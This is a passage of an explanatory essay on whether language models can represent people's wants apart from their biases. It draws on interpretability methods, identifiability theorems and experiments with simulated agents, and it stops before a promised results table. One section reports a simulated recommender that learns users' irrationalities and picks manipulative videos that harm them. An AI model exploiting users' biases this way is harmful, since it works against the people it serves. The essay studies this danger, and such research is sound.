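# Can learned models represent human values and human biases as separable features?

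## What the question asks, and how one looks inside a model

Computer systems that converse with people learn largely from records of what people wrote, what they chose and which of two answers they rated higher. These records reflect what people want, but also their false beliefs, their habits of bad reasoning and the effects of other people's salesmanship, and these are not labeled separately in the data. Interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research, studies the numbers inside a trained network as well as its outputs. Researchers can use it to investigate whether a network that has learned about people represents their wants separately from their mistakes.

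A man asks a chat assistant to confirm that a supplement will cure his insomnia. He wants to sleep, and he mistakenly believes the supplement works because he remembers the two good nights that followed a dose and has forgotten the bad ones. He would also accept any answer given in a confident tone.

An assistant that acts on his wish to sleep tells him the supplement probably won't help, then asks about coffee and bedtimes. An assistant that acts on his belief tells him it will. An assistant that acts on his weakness for a confident tone could persuade him to buy almost anything, including a more expensive supplement. He may well thank the second assistant more warmly than the first.

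Here, a person's value, or want, is what they are trying to bring about or would endorse, rather than what they happen to do or say. A bias is a systematic way in which their judgement or choice departs from what would serve their values. In the example, the bias is the habit of counting only the good nights, and the false belief is its result. Persuadability is how easily something other than a good reason can shift a person's beliefs or choices.

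A designer has a practical reason to want these stored separately, because they change at different times. If the man reads a decent trial and gives up on the supplement, he still wants to sleep, and the assistant should keep helping him with that. If the network held only one quantity, something like "a yes will please him", it could not drop the belief and keep the want. *Mind Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that a system should hold explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs and goals, treat the user's behaviour as evidence for them, and revise them as evidence comes in. Separate storage would also let an overseer monitor whether the assistant's record of the man's persuadability affects its choice of tone. Deleting that record is not obviously the right response, since a careful assistant could use it to speak more tentatively.

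Looking inside a model is useful because the man's words have more than one possible explanation. Someone who enjoys the ritual of an evening pill, and has no false beliefs about what it does, might send the same message and make the same purchase. There is a proof that no amount of such behaviour can determine which explanation is right without further assumptions.

### Modelling a bias and having one

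A network can represent the man's habit of counting good nights without having the same habit. It can also overrate testimonials in its own answers while containing no information about him.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the difference between representing a belief and holding it with an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article has one anonymous author. A language model that learns to predict the next sentence of these articles has to infer from the opening sentences which kind of author is writing, so it comes to represent each group's beliefs. This does not imply that the model holds any of them, and its output as a whole is as contradictory as the encyclopedia.

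Most studies measure either the bias a model represents in someone else or the bias it shows in its own answers, and readers often confuse the two. A researcher who gives a model a questionnaire from the psychology of judgement and sees the usual human errors has learned about the model's own answers. A pattern in the network's internal numbers that reveals whether the user is overconfident is instead a finding about what the model represents. Summaries describe both findings as "the model encodes overconfidence".

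Intervening on the network doesn't necessarily show whether a feature represents someone else's bias or the model's own. Andreas also argues that once a language model has inferred an author's beliefs, those beliefs shape the text it produces. Strengthening the representation of a gullible author may therefore make the output gullible, which looks just like a bias of the model's own. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask the model both what the man believes about the supplement and whether the supplement works. If an intervention changes only the answer about his belief, it has probably affected a representation of the man.

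### The tools

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the network computes a list of numbers for each token, and these lists are its activations. Each token position also has a running list, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as:

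new stream = old stream + output of the attention part + output of the feed-forward part

The attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part transforms it at each position separately. Real streams have thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show how the tools work.

Say the stream starts at (1, 1) for a customer who wants to build muscle and has accurate beliefs about a supplement. If the customer wants sleep instead, some layer adds (3, 0). If the customer is mistaken about the supplement, another layer adds (1, 2). That gives four possible activations. Both additions apply to the man with insomnia, so his activation is (5, 3).

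| | Right about the supplement | Mistaken about it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants muscle | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Wants sleep | (4, 1) | (5, 3) |

A direction is a line in this space along which some property appears to vary. Here (3, 0) is a direction for wanting sleep and (1, 2) is a direction for being mistaken. One measures how far an activation lies along a direction by projecting it onto that direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the direction's length. Projecting the man's activation onto (3, 0) gives (5 × 3 + 3 × 0) / 3 = 5.

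In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer an architectural explanation for why such a simple method might work on a deep network. Later parts of a transformer take information from the residual stream through linear maps, which are weighted sums with fixed weights. Any property that such a map picks up across many contexts must therefore lie in a fixed subspace, in the simplest case a single line. Their theorem covers only properties picked up this way, and nobody has shown that a person's wants must be among them. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

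A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. For example, in the table, the rule "first number above 3" picks out exactly the people who want sleep, and "second number above 2" picks out exactly the people who are mistaken.

Difference in means is a way to find a direction without training a classifier:

v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

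The two activations for wanting sleep average (4.5, 2) and the two for wanting muscle average (1.5, 2), so v = (3, 0). The same calculation for being mistaken gives (3.5, 3) − (2.5, 1) = (1, 2). The method recovers both directions only because the table includes all four kinds of customer. Suppose a researcher had collected only sleepless people who are mistaken and muscle-builders who are right. The difference would be (5, 3) − (1, 1) = (4, 2), which is the sum of the two directions, and no calculation on those two groups could separate them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that when two concepts always occur together in the data, no method can separate them without extra assumptions. People mostly make mistakes about things they care about, so want and error will often overlap almost completely in records of real people.

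Steering means adding a direction v to the model's activation h while it runs and watching whether its behaviour changes. The new activation is h + αv, where α sets the strength. Subtracting one unit of the error direction from the man's activation gives (5, 3) − (1, 2) = (4, 1), which is where a sleepless customer with accurate beliefs would be. If the network uses this direction to represent his error, the assistant should now reply as if to someone with no false beliefs about the supplement.

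Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find which parts cause a difference in output. One runs the model on the mistaken man's message, runs it again on a version where he has the facts right, and carries some of the numbers across. Copying only the second number turns (5, 3) into (5, 1). The effect is the change in some score M, for instance the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no":

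effect = M(original run) − M(run with the copied numbers)

If M falls from 2 to −1, the effect is 3, and the second number matters to the answer.

The last tool, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. With a fixed offset of (1, 1), a good dictionary would rewrite the man's (5, 3) as the offset plus (3, 0) for the want and (1, 2) for the error, with every other entry at zero. Training minimises the difference between the activation and its rewritten version, plus a penalty on how much of the dictionary is in use. In the standard version, the penalty is roughly the total length of the pieces, which is 3 for the want plus about 2.2 for the error, or 5.2 together. One merged entry (4, 2), "sleepless and mistaken", gives the same result with a penalty of about 4.5. If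 nearly every sleepless customer in the data is also mistaken, training can therefore favour the merged entry over separate features for the want and the error.

### Three senses of "separable"

Want and error might be separable in the sense that a probe can read each one separately. To test this, one can score a probe for each on people whose wants and errors vary independently. If the two vary together, a "want" probe may actually be detecting error and still give the right answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recommends the same check for a different claim, finding cases where one thing occurs without the other to learn which of them an internal state tracks.

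A probe's perfect score on crossed cases shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, since activations can carry information that no later layer uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, argue that finding out whether the model uses it requires intervening on the model. Studying the probe's weights more closely isn't enough, they argue, because the features a probe relies on need not be the ones that drive the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which parts of a network influence the answer although probes recover little from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

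A different claim is that want and error lie along different directions. To test it, researchers find both directions and measure the angle between them. In the example, (3, 0) and (1, 2) are about 63 degrees apart. Researchers tend to hope for 90 degrees, but in a real network they will often get close to that by chance, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

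The angle between two directions also doesn't determine whether they work independently. That depends on how the rest of the network reads them. Suppose later layers compute the man's want from the first number alone. Removing his error, by subtracting (1, 2), then lowers the want reading from 5 to 4, even though the two directions are different. If later layers instead compute twice the first number minus the second, the want reading is 7 both before and after the subtraction. The angle is 63 degrees in both cases. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes an assumption called causal separability, under which concepts that don't logically interfere can be changed independently. Such concepts are perpendicular under a suitable measure of angle, which may differ from the ordinary one.

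A popular hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues call unproven, is that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. If so, the features cannot all be perpendicular. In the two-number stream, want and error already use both dimensions, so a direction for the man's persuadability would have to overlap at least one of them.

In the most demanding sense, want and error are separable if one can change either without changing the other. The test is to steer or patch one and measure both. Mueller and colleagues score this by selectivity, which is the size of the effect on the intended concept divided by the summed effects on the others. In the version where later layers read the first number, subtracting (1, 2) moves the error reading by 2 and the want reading by 1, so selectivity is 2. They distinguish selectivity from disjointness, which holds when steering two features at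 once has exactly the sum of their separate effects. The example is disjoint because everything in it is addition, yet removing the error still changes the want reading. Mueller and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough to show that two features occupy separate spaces; one also has to check how the behaviour changes.

This is the best of the tests, but steering can push a model outside its normal range. Subtracting the error direction three times instead of once moves the man from (5, 3) to (2, −3). No customer in the table has a second number below 1, so the assistant's next reply comes from a state that no message would have produced. Patching has a milder form of the same problem, since the (5, 1) above isn't in the table either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural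 activations fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.4 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper shows that with enough patches this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

An activation outside the normal range is sometimes harmless, for example when later layers ignore the direction in which it is unusual. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" only when it triggers computation that ordinary inputs never do. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examines the most awkward of these cases, where an intervention produces the answer the researcher predicted but through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A steering result that appears to cleanly separate what people want from the errors they make could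 be such a case. Small interventions that keep activations close to those from real messages, like the single step from (5, 3) to (4, 1), are more trustworthy than large ones.

### What a positive answer would look like

The answer is yes if a model has one feature that depends only on what a person wants and another that depends only on their error. The table contains such a pair. Twice the first number minus the second is 7 for everyone who wants sleep and 1 for everyone who wants muscle, whether or not they are mistaken. The second number is 3 for everyone who is mistaken and 1 for everyone else, whatever they want. The direction that difference in means found is a worse measure of what a person wants, because its value rises from 4 to 5 when someone who wants sleep is mistaken.

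In a real model, the two features would also have to affect its behaviour. Turning down the error feature should make the assistant stop treating the man as a believer in the supplement, while still trying to help him sleep. Changing the want feature from sleep to muscle should make it talk about muscle instead, while still treating him as a believer. Neither change should alter the assistant's own answer about whether the supplement works. If one does, the features may represent the model's opinions rather than its picture of the man. The error feature should also respond to the same habit in other settings, such as a gambler remembering only his wins, because a feature that responds only to talk of supplements would represent the topic rather than the error.

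## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

A network needs information that distinguishes what people want from their errors if it is to learn a separate feature for each. Records of what people do are the most plentiful source, but they are insufficient, and collecting more of them would not help.

To isolate the difficulty, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano poses an "easy goal inference problem", in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to produce a rough account of what the person wants, in any sensible form. Christiano regards even this problem as wide open.

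For the man with insomnia, one row of the table might record that he buys another bottle after two good nights, and another that he stops after reading a decent trial. Each row pairs a situation with an action, but none records whether the action was a mistake. Asking him whether the last bottle was a mistake doesn't solve this, because his answer is also behaviour, and he may be wrong about that too.

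Making a model more accurate, the usual way to improve it, here only makes it better at imitating the man. A model that predicts the whole table perfectly will, if it shops for him, buy every bottle he would have bought. To do better than he does at getting him the sleep he wants, an assistant has to choose differently from him in the rows where he errs. A score for predictive accuracy penalises every such difference, whether it corrects a mistake or ignores a want. Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair" because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the system should discard and which it should keep.

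Crude error models work in narrow domains. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, often assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. That assumption may be good enough for driving from one place to another. But the man doesn't forget bad nights at random, so a method based on random mistakes will wrongly infer from his regular purchases that he has a steady desire for pills. Christiano doubts that this approach could work for designing a city or running a company.

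### Three accounts of the same purchases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn the difficulty into theorems. They describe a person with three objects. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. A policy π lists the action the person takes in each situation, like Christiano's table. A planner p is a map from reward functions to policies, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases:

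p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce that person's policy, π. The theorems assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so observing more behaviour would provide no new information.

Suppose the man buys a bottle after every bad night and never after a good one. At least three pairs fit this policy exactly.

| Pair | Reward for what he does | Reward for anything else | How the planner chooses |
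|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and outputs the policy |

According to the greedy pair, he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does. According to the anti-greedy pair, he hates buying the pills and always does what he hates. According to the indifferent pair, he wants nothing and runs on habit. An assistant that accepted the greedy pair would help him buy more pills, and one that accepted the anti-greedy pair would try to stop him. An assistant that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything.

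None of these is a sensible account of a person, but sensible accounts have a similar problem. For any planner p, let its negative be −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. So if the correct account is that the man wants to sleep but plans with a faulty memory, his behaviour fits equally well with an account in which he wants to stay awake but plans as if he wanted to sleep, with the same faulty memory.

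More generally, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π whatever the reward meets this condition. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without assumptions about the planner.

An assistant might still hope to find a cautious course of action that does tolerably well whatever the man wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that it can't. The regret of a policy is the value it misses compared with the best policy for the true reward:

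Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R)

For any policy the assistant adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. For example, if the assistant makes a single choice between encouraging the purchase and discouraging it, and one option is worth 1 to the man and the other −1, choosing wrongly gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 1. No strategy can guarantee less, because every strategy picks one of the options at least half the time, and that option may be the wrong one.

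Researchers had known for decades that behaviour leaves rewards partly undetermined, but much of the older ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision, for instance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the version familiar to economists, in which the probabilities of a person's choices reveal only differences in long-run value:

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

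Here Q(s, a) is the total value the person expects from taking action a in situation s. If the man buys three times out of four, buying is worth log 3 (about 1.1) more to him than not buying. This difference could come from how much he wants to sleep, how likely he thinks the pill is to work, or how heavily he discounts the future.

Restricting one of these quantities can make it possible to infer another. In one of the paper's examples, a player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Because the reward is fixed, the player's choices reveal their beliefs. Experiments that learn biases from tasks with known rewards use the same method. It is less useful for insomnia, where what the person wants is part of the question.

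Even knowing what kind of bias a person has may not be enough. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays and may reverse their own plans as a temptation gets close. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for such people, behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the policy that would serve them best.

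### Preferring the simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, cannot separate wants from mistakes, although it usually helps scientists choose between explanations of the same data. They argue that it fails even though "he wants to sleep but forgets the bad nights" sounds simpler than "he wants to stay awake and fails in an elaborately backward way". They prove part of the argument and conjecture the rest.

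The complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The shortest program that outputs any compatible pair can be extended with a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward and produces π. Another short instruction turns π into one of the three pairs in the table, for example by assigning reward 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. If the two instructions together never add more than c bits, the programming language is called "c-reasonable", and all three pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. For example, if that pair takes a million bits and c is 200, the greedy account of the man takes at most 1,000,200. By the same reasoning, the complexity of any pair is within c bits of that of its negative.

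The language has to be reasonable because the result would be false in one invented to encode the correct account as a single character and make every other account enormously long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but in ordinary ones the extra instructions amount to a few lines.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any account people would endorse is much longer than the shortest one that fits the behaviour. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's judgement, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the planner would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann add that much of this information isn't in the policy. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree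 about which choice in a puzzle about risk is rational, sometimes contradicting their own earlier answers.

These reasons show that a realistic account is long, but the conjecture holds only if it is longer than the alternatives. Human behaviour is very complicated, and wants combined with biased planning may be the shortest way to generate it. The three degenerate pairs would then all be slightly longer, since each has to contain the policy, and applying the razor would give the right account. One could also make the same argument against physics, where "no laws, only a list of everything that happens" fits all the data, and few physicists would be troubled by it.

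This objection does weaken the conjecture, but I would not rest much on the razor even if the objection is right.

 

Suppose the correct account is the shortest, and its negative is ten bits longer. A common rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, which would favour the correct account by about a thousand to one. But an equally reasonable programming language could shift the lengths by more than ten bits and make the negative more probable. The choice of programming language shouldn't determine whether we conclude that the man wants to sleep.

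Occam's razor still fails if we count a program's running time as well as its length. The greedy account is slower, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent account runs as fast as the policy itself.

### A chocolate auction

The ambiguity can arise in a simple auction. Someone bids for milk or dark chocolate, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. They value their favourite kind at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions an irrelevant number, either 60 or 0, and then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". The bids are as follows.

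| | After hearing 60 | After hearing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk ("sweet") | €50 | €30 |
| Dark ("sour") | €40 | €20 |

At least two explanations fit these four bids. The natural one is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and has an anchoring bias, which moves each bid €10 towards the number. Another is that the bidder is unbiased but has a taste for naming a price close to a number they have just heard, and satisfying it is worth €10 to them.

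The preference for milk is just as uncertain. Suppose the bidder really prefers dark, but the word "sweet" irrationally raises their bids by €10 and "sour" lowers them by €10. Their bid for milk then rises from €30 to €40 and their bid for dark falls from €40 to €30, so they appear to prefer milk. Or the words might change how much they enjoy the chocolate, in which case the effect is part of their tastes.

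| What explains the higher bids for milk | The number's pull is a bias | The number's pull is a taste |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers milk | Fits | Fits |
| Prefers dark, and the words bias the bids | Fits | Fits |
| Prefers dark, and the words change the enjoyment | Fits | Fits |

Picking one of the six takes about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) of information that the bids don't contain. The choice matters to anyone trying to help, because keeping quiet about the number would protect a biased bidder but deprive the other kind of a small pleasure.

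Another experiment, such as letting the bidder choose the number, can separate the two explanations only if we assume that the bidder wants to keep their money and is reasonably good at doing so. Under that assumption, someone who enjoys matching the number should pick 0, for the pleasure of naming a low price, while someone who knows they are prone to anchoring should pick the price they meant to bid anyway. Without it, we can say that an unbiased bidder also likes choosing numbers near their own valuation, and this explanation fits the bids too.

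Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how much experiments can and can't do. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and an observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. Say the man sleeps well on half the nights he takes the supplement. He registers 90% of those nights correctly but remembers 30% of the bad nights as good. The success rate he perceives is

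0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6

Another man has a perfect memory, and the supplement works for him on 60% of nights. If the same correspondence holds for every option, and the two men start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way, their choices have identical probabilities however long the observer watches. In simulations of up to 800 choices, classifiers correctly identified which kind of user made the choices 50.0% of the time.

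The result changes for confirmation bias, where people dismiss failures more readily the more confident they already are. Biechy and colleagues let the observer force an option to fail. An accurate learner soon gives up on that option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The simulated observer could tell the two apart almost completely after 16 to 27 rounds. The paper acknowledges that nobody should do this to real users, because it means fabricating outcomes. The test can also fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the person already believes, and it is still unknown whether passive watching could ever reveal confirmation bias.

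This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. A complete policy already includes what the man would do after sixteen failures in a row. The test works because the observer considers only two kinds of user, accurate learners and people with confirmation bias. A man who enjoys the ritual of an evening pill would also persist through sixteen failures, and the test would classify him as biased.

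Excluding the man who likes the ritual is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Such assumptions specify what counts as a value or a mistake, and they cannot be learned by observing behaviour. People judge each other's irrationality every day and often agree. Since the theorems apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share many of these assumptions, mostly without noticing. The same limit applies when the data are people's ratings.

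### What access to the internals changes

Sometimes the mechanism between what a person observes and what they do can settle what they want when the observations and actions alone cannot. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand and has to call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds those two cards. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

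Reading the program Alice runs could show what she wants, but only by relying on the names of its variables. If the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants Bob. But a variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and brains and neural networks don't have named variables.

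There are three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in response to every input. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, including its parts and how they connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds what each part does, for example that one holds beliefs, another holds preferences and a third selects actions.

Simplicity helps in going from the black box to the white box, because it rules out algorithms with pointless machinery, but it is little help in deciding which parts of the algorithm to call beliefs or preferences. If the only requirement is that a "beliefs" part and a "preferences" part both feed into an "action selector", one can draw the boundary of the action selector around nearly the whole algorithm and leave the other two parts to do little more than pass signals along. This gives the indifferent planner again. Drawing the boundary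 of "preferences" around nearly everything gives the greedy planner. One could exclude both by requiring, say, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, but that is another assumption about what a preference is.

Interpretability gives researchers white-box access to a language model, but not to the people it learned from. If an assistant had learned about the man only from his purchases, its internal variables would carry the same ambiguity as the purchases, and a probe could at best show which explanation of them the assistant had adopted. The researcher also chooses the names for what the probe detects, and makes a normative assumption each time they label a training example "mistaken".

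Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, predicts that any quantity one can derive from a policy in a simple or natural way will typically be a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. In the auction, for example, a natural summary of the bids is that the bidder offers €10 more for milk than for dark. That €10 is all taste if the bidder prefers milk, but it is −€10 of taste plus €20 of bias if the bidder prefers dark and reacts irrationally to the words. A method that looked for patterns in many people's bids would easily find the €10 premium, but the bids would give no basis for splitting it into taste and bias.

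The prediction is plausible but doesn't strictly follow from the theorems. A variable inside a network could track wants and nothing else, and the theorems would only prevent anyone from establishing this from behaviour. Experiments can therefore test Armstrong's claim, provided the experimenter knows the wants and biases of the people involved.

### Labelling a few examples

Some normative assumptions are unavoidable, so the practical question is how many a system needs. Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a handful of cases, such as "anchoring, as in this story, is a bias" or "people often fail to think of options they have never seen". The system generalises from these to its own categories, which match what people mean by preferences, beliefs and biases. It can then use novels, encyclopedias and psychology papers, which are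 full of people discussing one another's wants and mistakes.

Without labels, the literature on human bias is just more behaviour for a system to model. The system could predict every sentence of a paper on anchoring and still treat the paper as something people wrote for their own reasons, much as a listener discounts a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong hopes that a few labels would let the system use such texts as information about bias, so that it would need far fewer additional labels.

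In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences aren't coherent categories. Anchoring closely resembles a taste, as in the auction, and has little in common with hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it all along, or with the illusion of control over chance events. Some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. The brain also reuses mechanisms, so moral judgements about purity, for instance, draw on disgust. A system trained on a few labelled biases might then classify those correctly but misclassify unfamiliar kinds. More labels would postpone the failure, and more intelligence wouldn't prevent it, because the examples wouldn't determine the boundary between biases and preferences.

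Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested a way to need fewer labels, which is to compare what people do with what they approve of. A man who scrolls on his phone until one in the morning may sincerely approve of going to bed at eleven. His wants and beliefs are presumably the same in both cases, Martin reasons, so the difference must come from bias. In the simplest version:

action = want + bias in acting
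approval = want + bias in approving

Subtracting the approval from the action cancels the want and leaves the difference between the two biases. That difference can reveal a bias, but it doesn't determine the want. If the action measures 8 and the approval 6, the want could be 6 with a bias of 2 in acting, or 5 with a bias of 3 in acting and 1 in approving. A bias that affects both equally disappears. For example, the man buys the supplement and approves of buying it because he misremembers the same nights each time. Martin accepts that some labels would still be necessary and treats the number of labels saved as an empirical question.

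In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid people to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke an axiom they had endorsed, participants could reconsider, and many revised the choice to fit the axiom. This is decent evidence that people can recognise some of their own mistakes. But this interpretation depends on the normative assumption that a considered judgement outranks a first choice, which most people would accept. It would also be hard to distinguish participants who had noticed an error from those who revised a choice merely to look consistent.

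A deeper objection is that preferences may not be part of the human algorithm at all. They might instead be a function of its parameters that only an observer computes, in which case the algorithm has no "preferences" part to find and label. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* makes a related criticism of economists who try to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. It argues that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that this picture is psychologically and philosophically problematic.

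*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* accepts much of this. It holds that people instinctively interpret each other as having preferences, and that this interpretation feels like a plain fact because everyone's is roughly the same. A commenter replied that preferring a happy life to one of agony is as objective as anything, and compared preferences to temperature, which is real even though its scale is arbitrary. The author answered that an outside observer without human empathy need not agree, and that an AI would need something like that empathy to interpret people as they interpret each other.

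The dispute matters less for interpretability than it might seem, because a language model learns to predict text by people who constantly attribute wants and mistakes to one another. Computing whatever function people use to do this would help the model predict their text, even if no part of a human brain corresponds to that function. A clean "want" feature in a model would then show that the model had learned the human way of interpreting people, which may be enough for an assistant trying to help the man sleep.

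### The danger of knowing which parts are biases

A system that separated wants from biases would also have learned people's weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for a system to learn people's irrationalities than their values. A system that has learned only people's values must offer them something they value to achieve its goals, while one that has learned only their irrationalities can do so only by exploiting those irrationalities.

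They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender, which picks one of 1,000 videos a day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre, and five that work on irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Then:

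chance of watching to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)
benefit to the user = 10 − 100 Δ_R²

A benefit of zero means the user would have done as well with some other activity. If a good video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6, the user finishes it with probability 0.52 and gets a benefit of 5. If a manipulative video has Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0.05, the user finishes it with probability 0.78 and gets a benefit of −10. The recommender picks the manipulative video.

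In the simulations, users finished about 77% of the videos from a recommender that had information about both their preferences and their irrationalities, and their average benefit was about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video the user would like best, users finished 46%, with an average benefit of about +3. Among the systems that maximised watching, those that started with information about preferences alone did the least harm, but they gradually learned the irrationalities too, and the benefit to users fell. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour.

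That advice is hard to follow, because learning values from behaviour requires some assumption about biases. The simulation also shows a less clear-cut danger than the conclusion suggests. Even the recommender that began with no knowledge of the user moved towards the same −2.4 as it learned what kept people watching. Knowing the user's irrationalities in advance made the exploitation start sooner, but the harm came from a goal that rewarded watching whether or not the user benefited. Keeping wants and biases merged inside such a system would therefore offer little protection.

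Separating wants from mistakes can also help protect people from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's wants when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those wants badly. The manipulative video fits this definition because the user finishes it and ends up 10 worse off than if they had done something else. Calculating that loss requires an estimate of what the user wants that isn't inferred from their viewing alone.

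## Experiments with simulated people whose biases are known

A researcher who writes a program to simulate a person can choose both what that person wants and what errors they make. A learner watches the simulated person act, and the researcher checks its conclusions against those in the program. Nobody can run this check on a real person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that experimenters can't assign a bias to a volunteer, who will have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Asking the volunteer what they want doesn't help much, because interpreting the answer takes a theory of how their biases affect it, and the experiment won't reveal whether that theory is wrong.

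### Learning how a person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated people walking around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carry rewards or penalties, and any move may fail and send the walker sideways. One simulated person plans perfectly. The others have these biases:

- The myopic walker looks only a few steps ahead and never notices a large reward further off.
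- The naive procrastinator discounts the future hyperbolically, sets out for the large reward and gives in to a smaller one on the way.
- The sophisticated procrastinator foresees that temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous path around it.
- The overconfident walker underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to the penalties.
- The underconfident walker makes long detours around penalties they would probably never have hit.

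Each of the six also has a noisy version, who picks better-looking actions more often than worse ones instead of always picking the best.

The learner has two parts, which correspond to the reward function and the planner in the previous section. The first is a list of rewards, one for each square. The second is a small neural network that takes a grid and a list of rewards and predicts the person's actions. Its structure is based on a standard planning calculation, but its weights are adjustable, so it can learn to make the same planning mistakes as the person. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the planner until it predicts the person's actions. If the planner is known, training can adjust the rewards instead. If neither is known, the impossibility theorem applies.

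Shah and colleagues get around the theorem by assuming that a person plans in the same way on all similar grids, and then adding one of two normative assumptions. The first is that the rewards on some tasks are known. The learner learns the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then uses that planner to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. The second is that the person is close to optimal. The learner first trains its planner to imitate 7,000 perfect plans, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 grids that the biased person walked.

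To score an inferred reward, the researchers compute the optimal plan for it and measure what percentage of the maximum true reward that plan collects. The first two columns below show the mean published scores for the six simulated people without noise and the six with noise.

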